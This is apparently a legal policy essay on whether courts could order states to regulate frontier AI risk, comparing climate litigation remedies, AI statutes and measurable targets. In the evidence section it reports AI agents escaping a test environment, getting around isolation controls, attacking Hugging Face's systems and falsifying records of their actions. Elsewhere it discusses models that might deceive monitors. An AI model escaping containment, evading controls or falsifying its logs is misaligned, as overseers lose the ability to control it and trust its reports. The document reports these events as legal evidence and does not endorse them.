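If the Committee waits until then, Switzerland will have three years left to meet a target that its own climate chief expects it to miss. The supervision has still been useful, because the government has had to give its reasons in public and the association has been able to answer them. But when Switzerland declined the Committee's invitation to fill the gap in its monitoring, the Committee asked for another explanation. The French judges could set a new, legally binding deadline in the same situation.

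### Leghari: a commission that answered to the court

A court can also create its own monitoring body. In a case brought by the farmer Asghar Leghari, the Lahore High Court appointed the Climate Change Commission, made officials responsible for particular tasks and kept the case open to hear progress reports, according to the environmental law network ELAW's *Leghari v. Federation of Pakistan*.

The commission, chaired by the lawyer Parvez Hassan, had sub-committees for water, farming, forests, coasts, disasters and energy. The record in the Lahore High Court's *Asghar Leghari Versus Federation of Pakistan, etc* (2018) shows that officials responsible for irrigation, energy and climate change were appearing before the judges by the final hearings. Bringing these officials before the court is an advantage of supervision in a country where several ministries share a problem and none takes responsibility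 for it.

The figure of 66% for completed priority actions deserves some caution because it came from the commission, which had been helping to complete them. Completing an action also doesn't mean that anyone became safer. Measures listed in International IDEA's *Leghari v Federation of Pakistan (Lahore High Court, 2015)* include appointing climate contacts in provincial departments and preparing background studies, which are sensible first steps but don't protect farms from drought.

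In January 2018 the court accepted the commission's final report, dissolved the commission and set up a Standing Committee on Climate Change with a chair and five other members, some of them from the government. ESCR-Net's *Leghari vs Federation of Pakistan* describes the committee as a more long-term body, but International IDEA found little public evidence of what it has done since.

In SAHSOL's *Asghar Leghari*, on the website of his old law school, Leghari calls climate litigation "by no means a panacea" and accepts that its impact may seem limited, though he still thinks it is necessary. The commission was most active while it reported to judges. If the Standing Committee published a yearly report, people could at least see whether it still meets.

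## What a court could hold a state to on frontier AI

Judges in the climate cases had existing standards to apply. AI laws provide fewer standards for judging a state's conduct because they mostly put duties on companies. A claimant suing a state needs a duty that falls on the state itself and a way for the judge to tell whether the state has fulfilled it.

The table lists the main candidates in December 2026 and the breach that a court could most easily find.

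| Law | What it requires of the state | Breach a court could find |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | A basic plan, guidelines and studies of harm | Having no plan or no guidelines |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A plan every three years that covers safety | A late plan, or one that leaves out safety |
| EU AI Act | National authorities and penalties, with the European Commission supervising frontier models | A missing national authority |
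| Council of Europe AI convention | Measures against risks to human rights | None directly, since the convention has no court |
| UK law | No general duty to regulate frontier AI | A human rights violation, but not a failure to propose a law |
| US federal law | A research strategy, updated every three years | At most, an overdue strategy |
| California's SB 53 | A yearly summary of incident reports | A missing summary |

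### Plans in Japan and South Korea

The government's duties under Japan's AI Promotion Act of June 2025 mostly concern promoting AI (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related*, official English text, Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The government must adopt a basic plan, write guidelines in line with international norms, and study cases in which misuse of AI has infringed people's rights. The plan must set out policies for AI research and use but need not address catastrophic risks. The Act sets no date for adopting the plan or for the government's promised review of the Act.

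Japan's cabinet adopted its first AI plan in December 2025 and its second in July 2026. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) goes further on safety than the AI Promotion Act requires. It describes the risks as "increasingly complex and serious" and warns that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, might find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human direction. The government promises to strengthen its AI Safety Institute, evaluate frontier models and keep the Act under review. The plan names a ministry for each task but gives no deadlines. A judge could hardly call it too vague, as the Irish Supreme Court did with Ireland's climate plan, because the Act requires so little detail.

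Japanese courts have held the state liable for failing to use its regulatory powers. In 2014 the Supreme Court did so because the government had failed, between 1958 and 1971, to require asbestos factories to install ventilation. But the workers in that case were already ill, the remedy was money, and the government already had the power to require ventilation. Japan's AI Promotion Act, by contrast, lets the government guide and advise companies but does not provide for licences or fines.

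South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires the science minister to adopt a master plan every three years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The plan must cover safety, among other subjects, according to a Vietnamese government summary, the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025). The minister "may" also set up a safety institute, so a court could not order the minister to do so. The Act also contains an "obligation to ensure AI safety" (Article 32 in the list published by the Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026), but this binds companies.

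A government committee approved the *Korea AI Action Plan* on 25 February 2026, with 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, according to Financial News (2026). The plan gives most of the recommendations a deadline, and 266 of them were due by the end of 2026, so it is much easier to check than the Japanese plan.

The plan sets firmer deadlines for building AI than for guarding against its worst effects. The science ministry had until June 2026 to plan a national superintelligence institute and has until the end of the year to open it. The National Intelligence Service is to work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could cause, but the plan sets no date for this work and no result to achieve. Some safety tasks do have deadlines. For example, officials must prepare measures by the end of 2026 against AI agents that malfunction or misuse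 their access to computer systems.

A ministry that missed one of these dates would not necessarily break the law, because the Act requires a plan and the plan only makes recommendations. A constitutional claim might be more promising, since South Korea's Constitutional Court could examine the AI Basic Act as it did the climate law. But the climate law set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050, and the AI Basic Act has no similar goal. The Act's purpose is to protect rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

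Taiwan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act* (2026) directs the government to follow principles such as human oversight and the safety of AI systems when it promotes AI. Judges might use these principles to interpret other laws, but the principles are probably too general for a court to find that the government has broken them.

### The European Union and the Council of Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates frontier models directly. Their providers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that only the Commission can enforce these rules. Anyone who thought enforcement too weak would therefore have to sue the Commission rather than a national government.

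Anyone who asked a court to make the European Commission enforce the AI Act against a frontier AI company would probably lose. Under the Act, the Commission "may" demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale or fine the company, and judges rarely order an authority to use a power that it is free not to use. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a banana trader force the Commission to take France to court, because the Commission could choose whether to do so.

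Member states have more definite duties, such as appointing authorities and setting penalties. The Commission can sue a state that fails to carry out these duties, and if the state disobeys the judgment, the Court of Justice can impose a penalty payment. But the national authorities mainly supervise products such as recruitment software, so enforcing these duties would do little to make frontier models safer.

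A claimant could also argue that the Act itself is too weak. LawAI points out that companies may not have to report a cyberattack that causes no physical damage, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and some violations of rights. The Commission reads the definition more broadly, but its guidelines do not bind courts or companies. The Act also may not cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells in the EU. A challenge to the Act would have to rely on the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so nobody can sue it in Strasbourg.

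The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to a general duty to regulate. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also consider whether it needs to ban or suspend particular uses.

The duty leaves states a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the convention excludes national security activities and most research on systems not yet available for use. It binds only states that have ratified it, and could not enter into force until five had done so. The parties meet to review how it is working, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A national court could still use the convention as evidence of what human rights require, as the Dutch Supreme Court used non-binding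 climate statements in *Urgenda*.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has relied mainly on its existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and which ministers set up without a statute. Parliament has given ministers some duties on AI, but these cover other subjects. For example, a 2025 data law gave them nine months to report on copyright and AI.

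British courts can also find that a public authority has violated the European Convention by failing to act. But the Human Rights Act 1998 excludes a failure to put a bill before Parliament, so a claimant could not win there by showing that the country needs an AI statute. They would have to identify something ministers could do under existing powers, or take the complaint to Strasbourg, where this exclusion does not apply.

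Most of the leading developers are American, but a claim would be especially difficult in the United States. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. Federal courts can order an agency to take a step that a statute specifically requires, but Congress has required little on AI safety, though it does require officials to produce a strategy for AI research and update it at least every three years.

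California's frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly imposes duties on developers. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, which publishes only an annual summary. LawAI criticises the law because three of the four kinds of incident count only if they have caused physical harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer often would not have to report the theft. The governor has issued an executive order telling officials to recommend a broader definition. Judges could order the office to publish a missing summary, but they would have no basis in SB 53 for ordering a better law.

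### The right to life as a duty to regulate

If there is no suitable statute, a claimant can argue that human rights already oblige the state to regulate frontier AI. One version of the argument relies on Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects the right to life. It has five steps:

1. A state must protect people's lives against private parties, including companies based in its territory.
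2. It must do so when a threat is reasonably foreseeable, and can be in breach before anyone dies.
3. Advanced AI is a reasonably foreseeable threat to life.
4. There are measures that would reduce the threat, such as licensing, security rules and supervision.
5. A state that has not taken adequate measures is therefore in breach.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, supports the first two steps. It also says the duty can cover people abroad if a company's activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on their lives. The fourth step is fairly secure too, because the European Court of Human Rights already expects such rules for dangerous industries.

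Such a duty would have a limit, because human rights courts ask only for reasonable measures and accept that governments have limited resources and other priorities. This answers the common objection that a government could always do more to prevent deaths, but it also gives a government a defence to the fifth step. The government could argue that its safety institute, its guidelines and its cooperation with developers were reasonable while knowledge of the risks was still developing.

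The choice of treaty affects what a claimant could gain. The United States ratified the UN treaty in 1992 but declared that its courts could not apply these rights directly. The country does not accept complaints from individuals, so only another state could bring a case to the Committee, which can recommend a remedy but cannot impose one. The US government also rejects the Committee's views on companies and on people abroad. In Europe, a claimant would make the same argument under Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention, and many national courts could issue a binding order if they found a breach.

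### Is the risk real and foreseeable?

The third step is the weakest. The "real and immediate risk" test under Article 2 comes from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. A claim about frontier AI would struggle to meet this test because nobody can say which model will kill people, or when.

The European Court has been more flexible where the activity is inherently dangerous. In *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020), police had interviewed a student about his violent internet posts but let him keep his gun, and the next day he killed ten people at his college. The judges did not think the police should have known of a real and immediate risk. They still found a violation, because taking the gun away was a reasonable precaution.

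*Cannavacciuolo and Others v Italy* (2025) concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of waste near Naples. The court held that the residents faced a serious and genuine risk to their lives. They did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness, and scientific uncertainty about its exact effects did not excuse the authorities. The court gave Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy, independent monitoring and a public information platform.

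These cases help, but both involved known dangers. Everyone knows that guns kill people, and Italian officials had known about the dumping for years. A frontier model is harder to compare because its worst harms would come from abilities it may not have yet, or from behaviour nobody has seen.

In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered a climate complaint against Australia by people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, off the country's northern coast. They said their islands could become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Committee rejected their right-to-life claim because that period left Australia time to protect them, but it found that Australia had already violated their rights to private and family life, home and culture. Someone suing a state over frontier AI might likewise do better under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private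 and family life and the home, than under the right to life.

Government statements are useful evidence that a state knows about a danger, as they were in *Urgenda*, and several governments have now described AI risks in official documents:

- In 2023 the White House's research strategy mentioned the "existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.
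- In July 2025 a new US administration warned that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and other weapons.
- In 2026 the South Korean and Japanese plans described the threats above.

These statements would make it hard for the governments to claim that nobody warned them. They are weaker evidence of how likely the harm is, because most describe it only as possible. A government lawyer could also argue that officials plan for many unlikely dangers, and that courts should not punish them for being careful.

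Expert opinion is also mixed. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which more than 100 experts helped to write, said that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. It also recorded wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Claimants gained more direct evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved and about 700 took part in the attack. They got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, and some falsified records of their actions. A June breach of an Australian government health portal also involved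 OpenAI's agents.

Before the July incident, a government could have called loss of control a theoretical problem. Now a claimant can show that a leading developer failed to contain its own models, and that the EU's regulator knew because OpenAI reported the incident to it. But LawAI found no physical damage, and breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than killing people. A court would need further evidence that a similar failure could, for example, shut down a hospital.

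The claimant should probably base the case on a narrower risk than human extinction. There is better evidence that a frontier model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, and a court could accept this without deciding whether AI might one day escape human control. Many measures, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft, would reduce both risks. But a government could respond to such a claim with rules that are just as narrow, for instance on biology alone.

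Claimants in Strasbourg also have to show that the risk affects them personally. KlimaSeniorinnen could sue as an association because the court made special rules for climate change. In the Italian waste case, the court declined to extend those rules to associations in pollution cases. An AI safety campaign group might face the same refusal, and an individual would have to show that a risk to everyone affected them directly enough. National courts can be more generous, as Dutch courts are with interest groups.

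### Court orders on deepfakes and automation

No court has yet ruled on whether a state must protect people from catastrophic AI risk, but courts in India and Brazil have ordered authorities to act on other AI-related problems.

In India, the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the journalist Rajat Sharma asked the Delhi High Court to make the government deal with deepfakes. Rohilla also wanted guidelines for regulating AI in general, according to Verdictum's *Centre To Form Committee To Frame Regulations On Deepfakes*. The government set up a committee on 20 November 2024, the day before a hearing.

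In Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the judges then gave the government a week to name the committee's members. They also required the committee to study foreign laws, such as the EU's, and to hear from victims, online platforms and websites that offer deepfakes, and they asked for a report "preferably within three months". By 24 March 2025 the committee had met twice, and the government asked for three more months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025). The court agreed and said it expected the report by the next hearing on 21 July (Storyboard18's *Delhi HC grants MeitY panel 3 months for detailed report on deepfake*).

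The order made officials explain themselves but did not require any regulation, and the word "preferably" made the deadline easy to miss. In February 2026 the Indian government introduced rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. It is unclear how much the case contributed, since ministers had their own reasons to act on deepfakes.

The same court moved much faster when it could identify the material. In January 2026 it granted two content creators an interim order against deepfake pornography that included removal of the material and blocking led by the technology ministry (Ojha, 2026, *Delhi HC Grants Sweeping Injunction Against AI-Generated Deepfake Pornography, Orders MeitY-Led Blocking*). Judges can order officials to block particular images without designing a policy. Frontier AI claims will rarely involve anything so specific, because claimants want to prevent harm that has not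 happened yet.

The Brazilian case is closer to the German and Korean climate rulings. Brazil's 1988 constitution gives workers a right to "protection in the face of automation" and requires Congress to set out that protection in law, but Congress had never done so. On 9 October 2025, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73*, Brazil's Supreme Court (the Supremo Tribunal Federal) unanimously held that this omission was unconstitutional and gave Congress 24 months to pass the law.

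Both houses of Congress had argued that they were not at fault because members had introduced many bills, some as early as the 1980s. Justice Luís Roberto Barroso replied that pending bills were not enough after almost 35 years. A court could give the same answer to a government with an unfinished AI bill, though perhaps not for some time. The attorney general had also argued that a court-imposed deadline for Congress would violate the separation of powers, but the judges set one.

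Congress has until October 2027 if the period runs from the judgment, or until February 2028 if it runs from publication in the official gazette, the Diário Oficial da União (2026), so it is too early to say whether the order has worked. The record from earlier cases is mixed. In 2007 the Supreme Court gave Congress 18 months to pass a law on creating new municipalities, and Congress missed the deadline. In 2019, after Congress had failed to criminalise homophobia, the court extended the existing law on racism to cover it until Congress acted.

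The ruling would be a doubtful precedent for restricting frontier AI in Brazil. The court could find an omission because the constitution expressly mentions automation, but the constitution has no such clause on dangerous AI models. The judges also held that protecting workers must not mean limiting technological progress, and suggested training and support for the unemployed instead. But they were weighing innovation against jobs, and might weigh it differently against people's lives.

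## Whether a court could set a number for AI risk

A target order on frontier AI would require the state to bring some measurable quantity to a fixed level by a certain date. The Dutch and Belgian courts could draw on five things when they made such orders about emissions, and the equivalents for AI are weaker or missing.

| What the courts had for emissions | Closest equivalent for frontier AI |
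|---|---|
| A measurable quantity, tonnes of greenhouse gas | The computing power used to train a model, as reported by its developer |
| A known link between the quantity and the harm | A loose link, because small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless |
| A range that governments had endorsed, 25–40% | None |
| A national share of the effort | None for most countries |
| Official statistics every year | Companies' own reports, in different formats |

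The missing national share matters because every country emits greenhouse gases and can cut its own, but companies in only a few countries, mainly the United States and China, train frontier models. A Dutch court order to cut frontier AI training in the Netherlands by 25% would have little effect, because hardly any happens there. The risk to Dutch residents comes mostly from models trained abroad. The Dutch state can control which of these models companies may offer in the country and how carefully officials check them, so a useful number would have to apply to the models or the checks.

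### Training compute

The number with the firmest legal basis comes from the EU's AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For most current models, developers can estimate the figure before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

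Training compute is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of what a model can do. ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, took only 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that the European Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, because the Act lets the Commission add models below the threshold individually.

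Developers also have several ways to stay under a compute limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. A model that can try a problem many times or reason about it at length may need only 10²⁴ training operations to do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. Under EU law, computing used for fine-tuning probably counts towards the total, but computing used to answer questions after release does not (*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). Regulators also have to trust developers' figures, because no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify them (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

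A fixed threshold also goes out of date quickly. The same paper reports that the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. The Hague District Court gave the Dutch state five and a half years to cut its emissions. If the trend continued for that long, computing power would double 11 times, making the largest training runs about 2,000 times bigger. Many ordinary models would then exceed a threshold that once covered only the most advanced ones. Better training methods would also let smaller models do dangerous things that used to require more computing power, so some dangerous models would fall below the threshold.

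The EU already has this problem. Its threshold reflects the technology of 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to a change. In September, Ansari still gave 10²⁵ as the figure in force. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so a member state could argue in court that the Commission has waited too long. But this would do little for anyone who wants more protection, because an update would probably raise the threshold and cover fewer models.

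There is also no agreed range from which a judge could take the minimum. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, and four of them would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. In *Urgenda*, the loose end of the range allowed developed countries only 1.25 times the emissions that the strict end did. The proposal with the strictest limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes compute as an available proxy and states a preference for limiting what models can do.

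### A maximum yearly probability

Older industries limit risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from nuclear power and aviation. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

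A court could in theory order the state to keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. The nuclear figure would need some adjustment because it is for the danger to one person. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a catastrophe that kills a million people amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, and many people would want a much stricter limit for an event that large. But the number would measure the harm itself, and it would not need updating each time developers found a cheaper way to train a model.

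The difficulty is finding out whether the state has complied. Suppose that catastrophes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per system-year, where a system-year is one AI system in use for one year. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent system-years is

e^(−rn)

If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians can rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The chance is exactly 5% when *rn* is about 3. The highest rate that a clean record cannot rule out is therefore

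r ≈ 3 ÷ n

If fifty systems run for two years without a catastrophe, those 100 system-years rule out only catastrophe rates above 3% per system per year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years with the same fifty systems.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the system-years are independent and the rate stays constant. A million copies of one model share the same flaws, so running them all for a year provides far less evidence than a million separate tests would. Developers also replace their models within months, before anyone could collect enough evidence about them, and a harmless model's record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

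Nuclear regulators could not have relied on experience either. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, with several serious accidents. Engineers instead break a plant or an aircraft down into parts whose failure rates they can measure, and work out how often several would fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Nobody can do this for a frontier model yet. Its internal parts have no known failure rates, and its safeguards may not be independent, since a model that learns to deceive one monitoring program may well deceive a similar one.

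Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, so they suggest using probabilities mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous. A government under a court order would have the same reason to produce low estimates. It could ask several consultants for an estimate and submit the lowest, and there would be no accident record to check it against. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define an acceptable risk, since this means weighing harms against benefits. A judge who chose the probability would be making that political decision for the regulators.

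### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should add safeguards or withhold a model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on severe risks, which they could define by capability, and several now publish such limits in their safety frameworks. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to create new biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds describe dangers much more directly than a count of operations does.

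Developers measure capabilities mostly by giving a model tests, but once it passes nearly all of them, the tests can no longer show how far its abilities go. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Most of the tests of whether models could work autonomously had reached this point, so Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

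The pace of change makes this worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, if a court gave the state 18 months, as in the Bonaire case, models could complete tasks 32 times as long by the deadline. A threshold that seemed cautious on the day of the judgment could be badly out of date by then.

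The companies also write the thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to both of its thresholds since the previous report. A judge could hardly measure a state's conduct against a limit that a private company can rewrite, even though these changes may well be improvements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the criticism that the company's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

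Even with a common threshold, companies could measure risk differently. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations assess the risk a model adds, but against different baselines. Suppose a new model gives better advice on making a pathogen than a search engine does, but no better than a rival's model already on sale. Its developer would find added risk if it used the search engine as the baseline, but none if it used the rival's model. If every company used rivals' models as the baseline, each could call its own model safe while the danger to the public grew.

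### What evaluators can measure now

An outside expert could help a court with these problems, as the High Council on Climate helped the French judges in Grande-Synthe. METR has probably come closest to this role for AI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

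In October, the METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

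The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had much better access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

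In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a court had ordered the state to keep models below that threshold, METR could not have told the court for certain whether the state had complied.

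Neither side puts a figure on the risk. Anthropic uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Between February and August it raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, but a reader cannot tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even over a few months. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and wants evaluators to publish far more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it. That would also help a court, since judges need to hear from experts who can challenge each other's conclusions.

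For now, an honest expert witness could tell a judge that the risk from a particular set of models was probably low, and explain why. That testimony could be enough to decide whether a state had ignored a danger, but it would not show whether the yearly risk was above or below 1 in 10,000.

### Counting the state's own checks

A court could avoid the problem of measuring risk by measuring the state's work instead, such as the share of frontier models that a public body tests before release. At the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023, governments and several developers supported such testing but did not set a percentage.

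This number has advantages for a target order. The state can control it, officials can count it every year, and a target of 100% would remain meaningful as models improved. A judge would also learn of a failure soon after it happened, whereas the Dutch had to wait more than a year for their emissions figures.

But the state could test every model and learn very little, because a one-hour test would count as much as a three-month investigation. The court could prevent this by saying how thorough the tests must be, but then it would be designing the policy. The percentage would also depend on which models counted as frontier models, so the court would need another threshold, probably one based on compute. With only eight such models a year, one disputed case would change the result by 12.5 percentage points.

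Companies could also avoid the tests by not releasing their best models. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. METR had access to such internal models when it assessed four developers early in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than tests of a single model at release. A better target might therefore be one assessment of each leading developer every six months. Most states would need help from the countries where the developers are based, because they have no power to inspect companies there.

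The number of qualified staff is another possible measure. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models in August 2026. A court could order the state to double a team like this, but would have no scientific basis for choosing 72 people over 50 or 200. The government could also meet the target by giving existing officials new job titles.

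### The AI Safety Report and the IPCC

In the emissions cases, judges could rely on the IPCC for their numbers. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 30 countries nominated experts to advise its writers. The report appears roughly once a year, which suits a fast-changing technology better than the five to seven years the IPCC takes to complete a full assessment.

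A court could cite the International AI Safety Report as evidence that a danger is known and that ways to reduce it exist, which would help a claimant show that the state has a duty to act. But the report contains nothing like the IPCC's 25–40% range for emissions cuts. Climate scientists had an agreed, though uncertain, formula for estimating warming from emissions, whereas AI researchers have none for estimating the probability of catastrophe from training compute or the number of models tested. More experts or more frequent reports would not by themselves produce such a formula.

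Member states approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so a government can't easily dismiss them in court. The AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, and its writers have the final say over its content. This protects their independence, but a government lawyer could more easily argue that the state never accepted the findings.

Governments have not endorsed a range for AI risk, although they repeatedly endorsed one for emissions. The closest they have come is a statement at the Seoul summit that they intended to identify thresholds for severe risks. A judge could conclude from this statement that there should be a number, but would have to find the number elsewhere.

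### The case for a number anyway

The best argument for a target order is that people can tell whether the state has obeyed it. A government ordered to take "adequate" measures against AI risk can always argue that it has done so, but one ordered to arrange an independent test of every model above 10²⁶ training operations has clearly failed if any such model goes untested. The government could still choose how to arrange the tests, whether through a licensing system, a contract with developers or a joint institute with other countries.

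Courts have also accepted imperfect numbers. The Dutch judges applied a range meant for developed countries as a group to one country, and the Brussels judges relied on a division of effort they suspected was unfair. Another Brussels court chose half a hectare as the threshold for its building freeze, although a slightly smaller site can be just as valuable to wildlife. Legislators do the same when they set speed limits, since the danger of driving at 80 km/h depends on the road, the weather and the driver. If judges had to wait for a perfect measure of AI risk, a state could neglect the danger until the science was settled.

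This argument works best for a number used to decide which models the state must check. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations for this purpose, and California and South Korea use 10²⁶ to identify the models subject to their strictest safety rules. A court elsewhere could treat these laws as modest evidence of agreement that a state should at least supervise models above 10²⁶. If that figure is somewhat wrong, officials will test a few harmless models or miss a few dangerous ones. A mistaken limit on acceptable risk could do far more damage, because a government that met it could claim that a court had approved any risk below it.

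An order to test models would still face the legal objection that it comes close to requiring a particular measure. The European Court of Human Rights refused to do that for the Austrians who wanted a ban on fossil fuel sales. A claimant would have a stronger case if the state had already promised such tests, because the court would then be enforcing the government's own policy, as the French judges did with the 40% target.

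The court could make the number go out of date more slowly by setting a relative threshold. It might require the state to arrange tests each year of the ten models with the most training compute, instead of every model above a fixed figure. The tests would then continue to cover frontier models without a new judgment. But a developer would not know in advance whether its model would be among the ten, and a small, specialised model such as ESM3 would never be included.

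## Orders to legislate, to explain or to halt, applied to frontier AI

A court that cannot find a defensible number for AI risk can still set parliament a deadline to legislate, require the government to give reasons, halt a state activity, or keep the case open. Much would depend on how these orders are worded, and they are easiest to compare when each is drafted for the same imagined state.

The state belongs to the Council of Europe but not to the EU, whose AI Act largely prevents member countries from adding restrictions. The state's AI Planning Act of 2025 requires the government to set out every three years how it will protect people from serious AI risks. In the plan for 2026, ministers promise little more than to follow developments and cooperate with industry. No law requires anyone to check whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid.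 One company in the country trains frontier models, sells them to several ministries and wants a permit for a second data centre.

An association and twelve residents sue the state in January 2027 under the Planning Act and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. On 1 March 2028 the country's highest court, which can review statutes as well as government decisions, rules in their favour. This is optimistic, because they would first have to prove that the risk is real and that they are entitled to sue, but assuming they win leaves only the remedy to decide.

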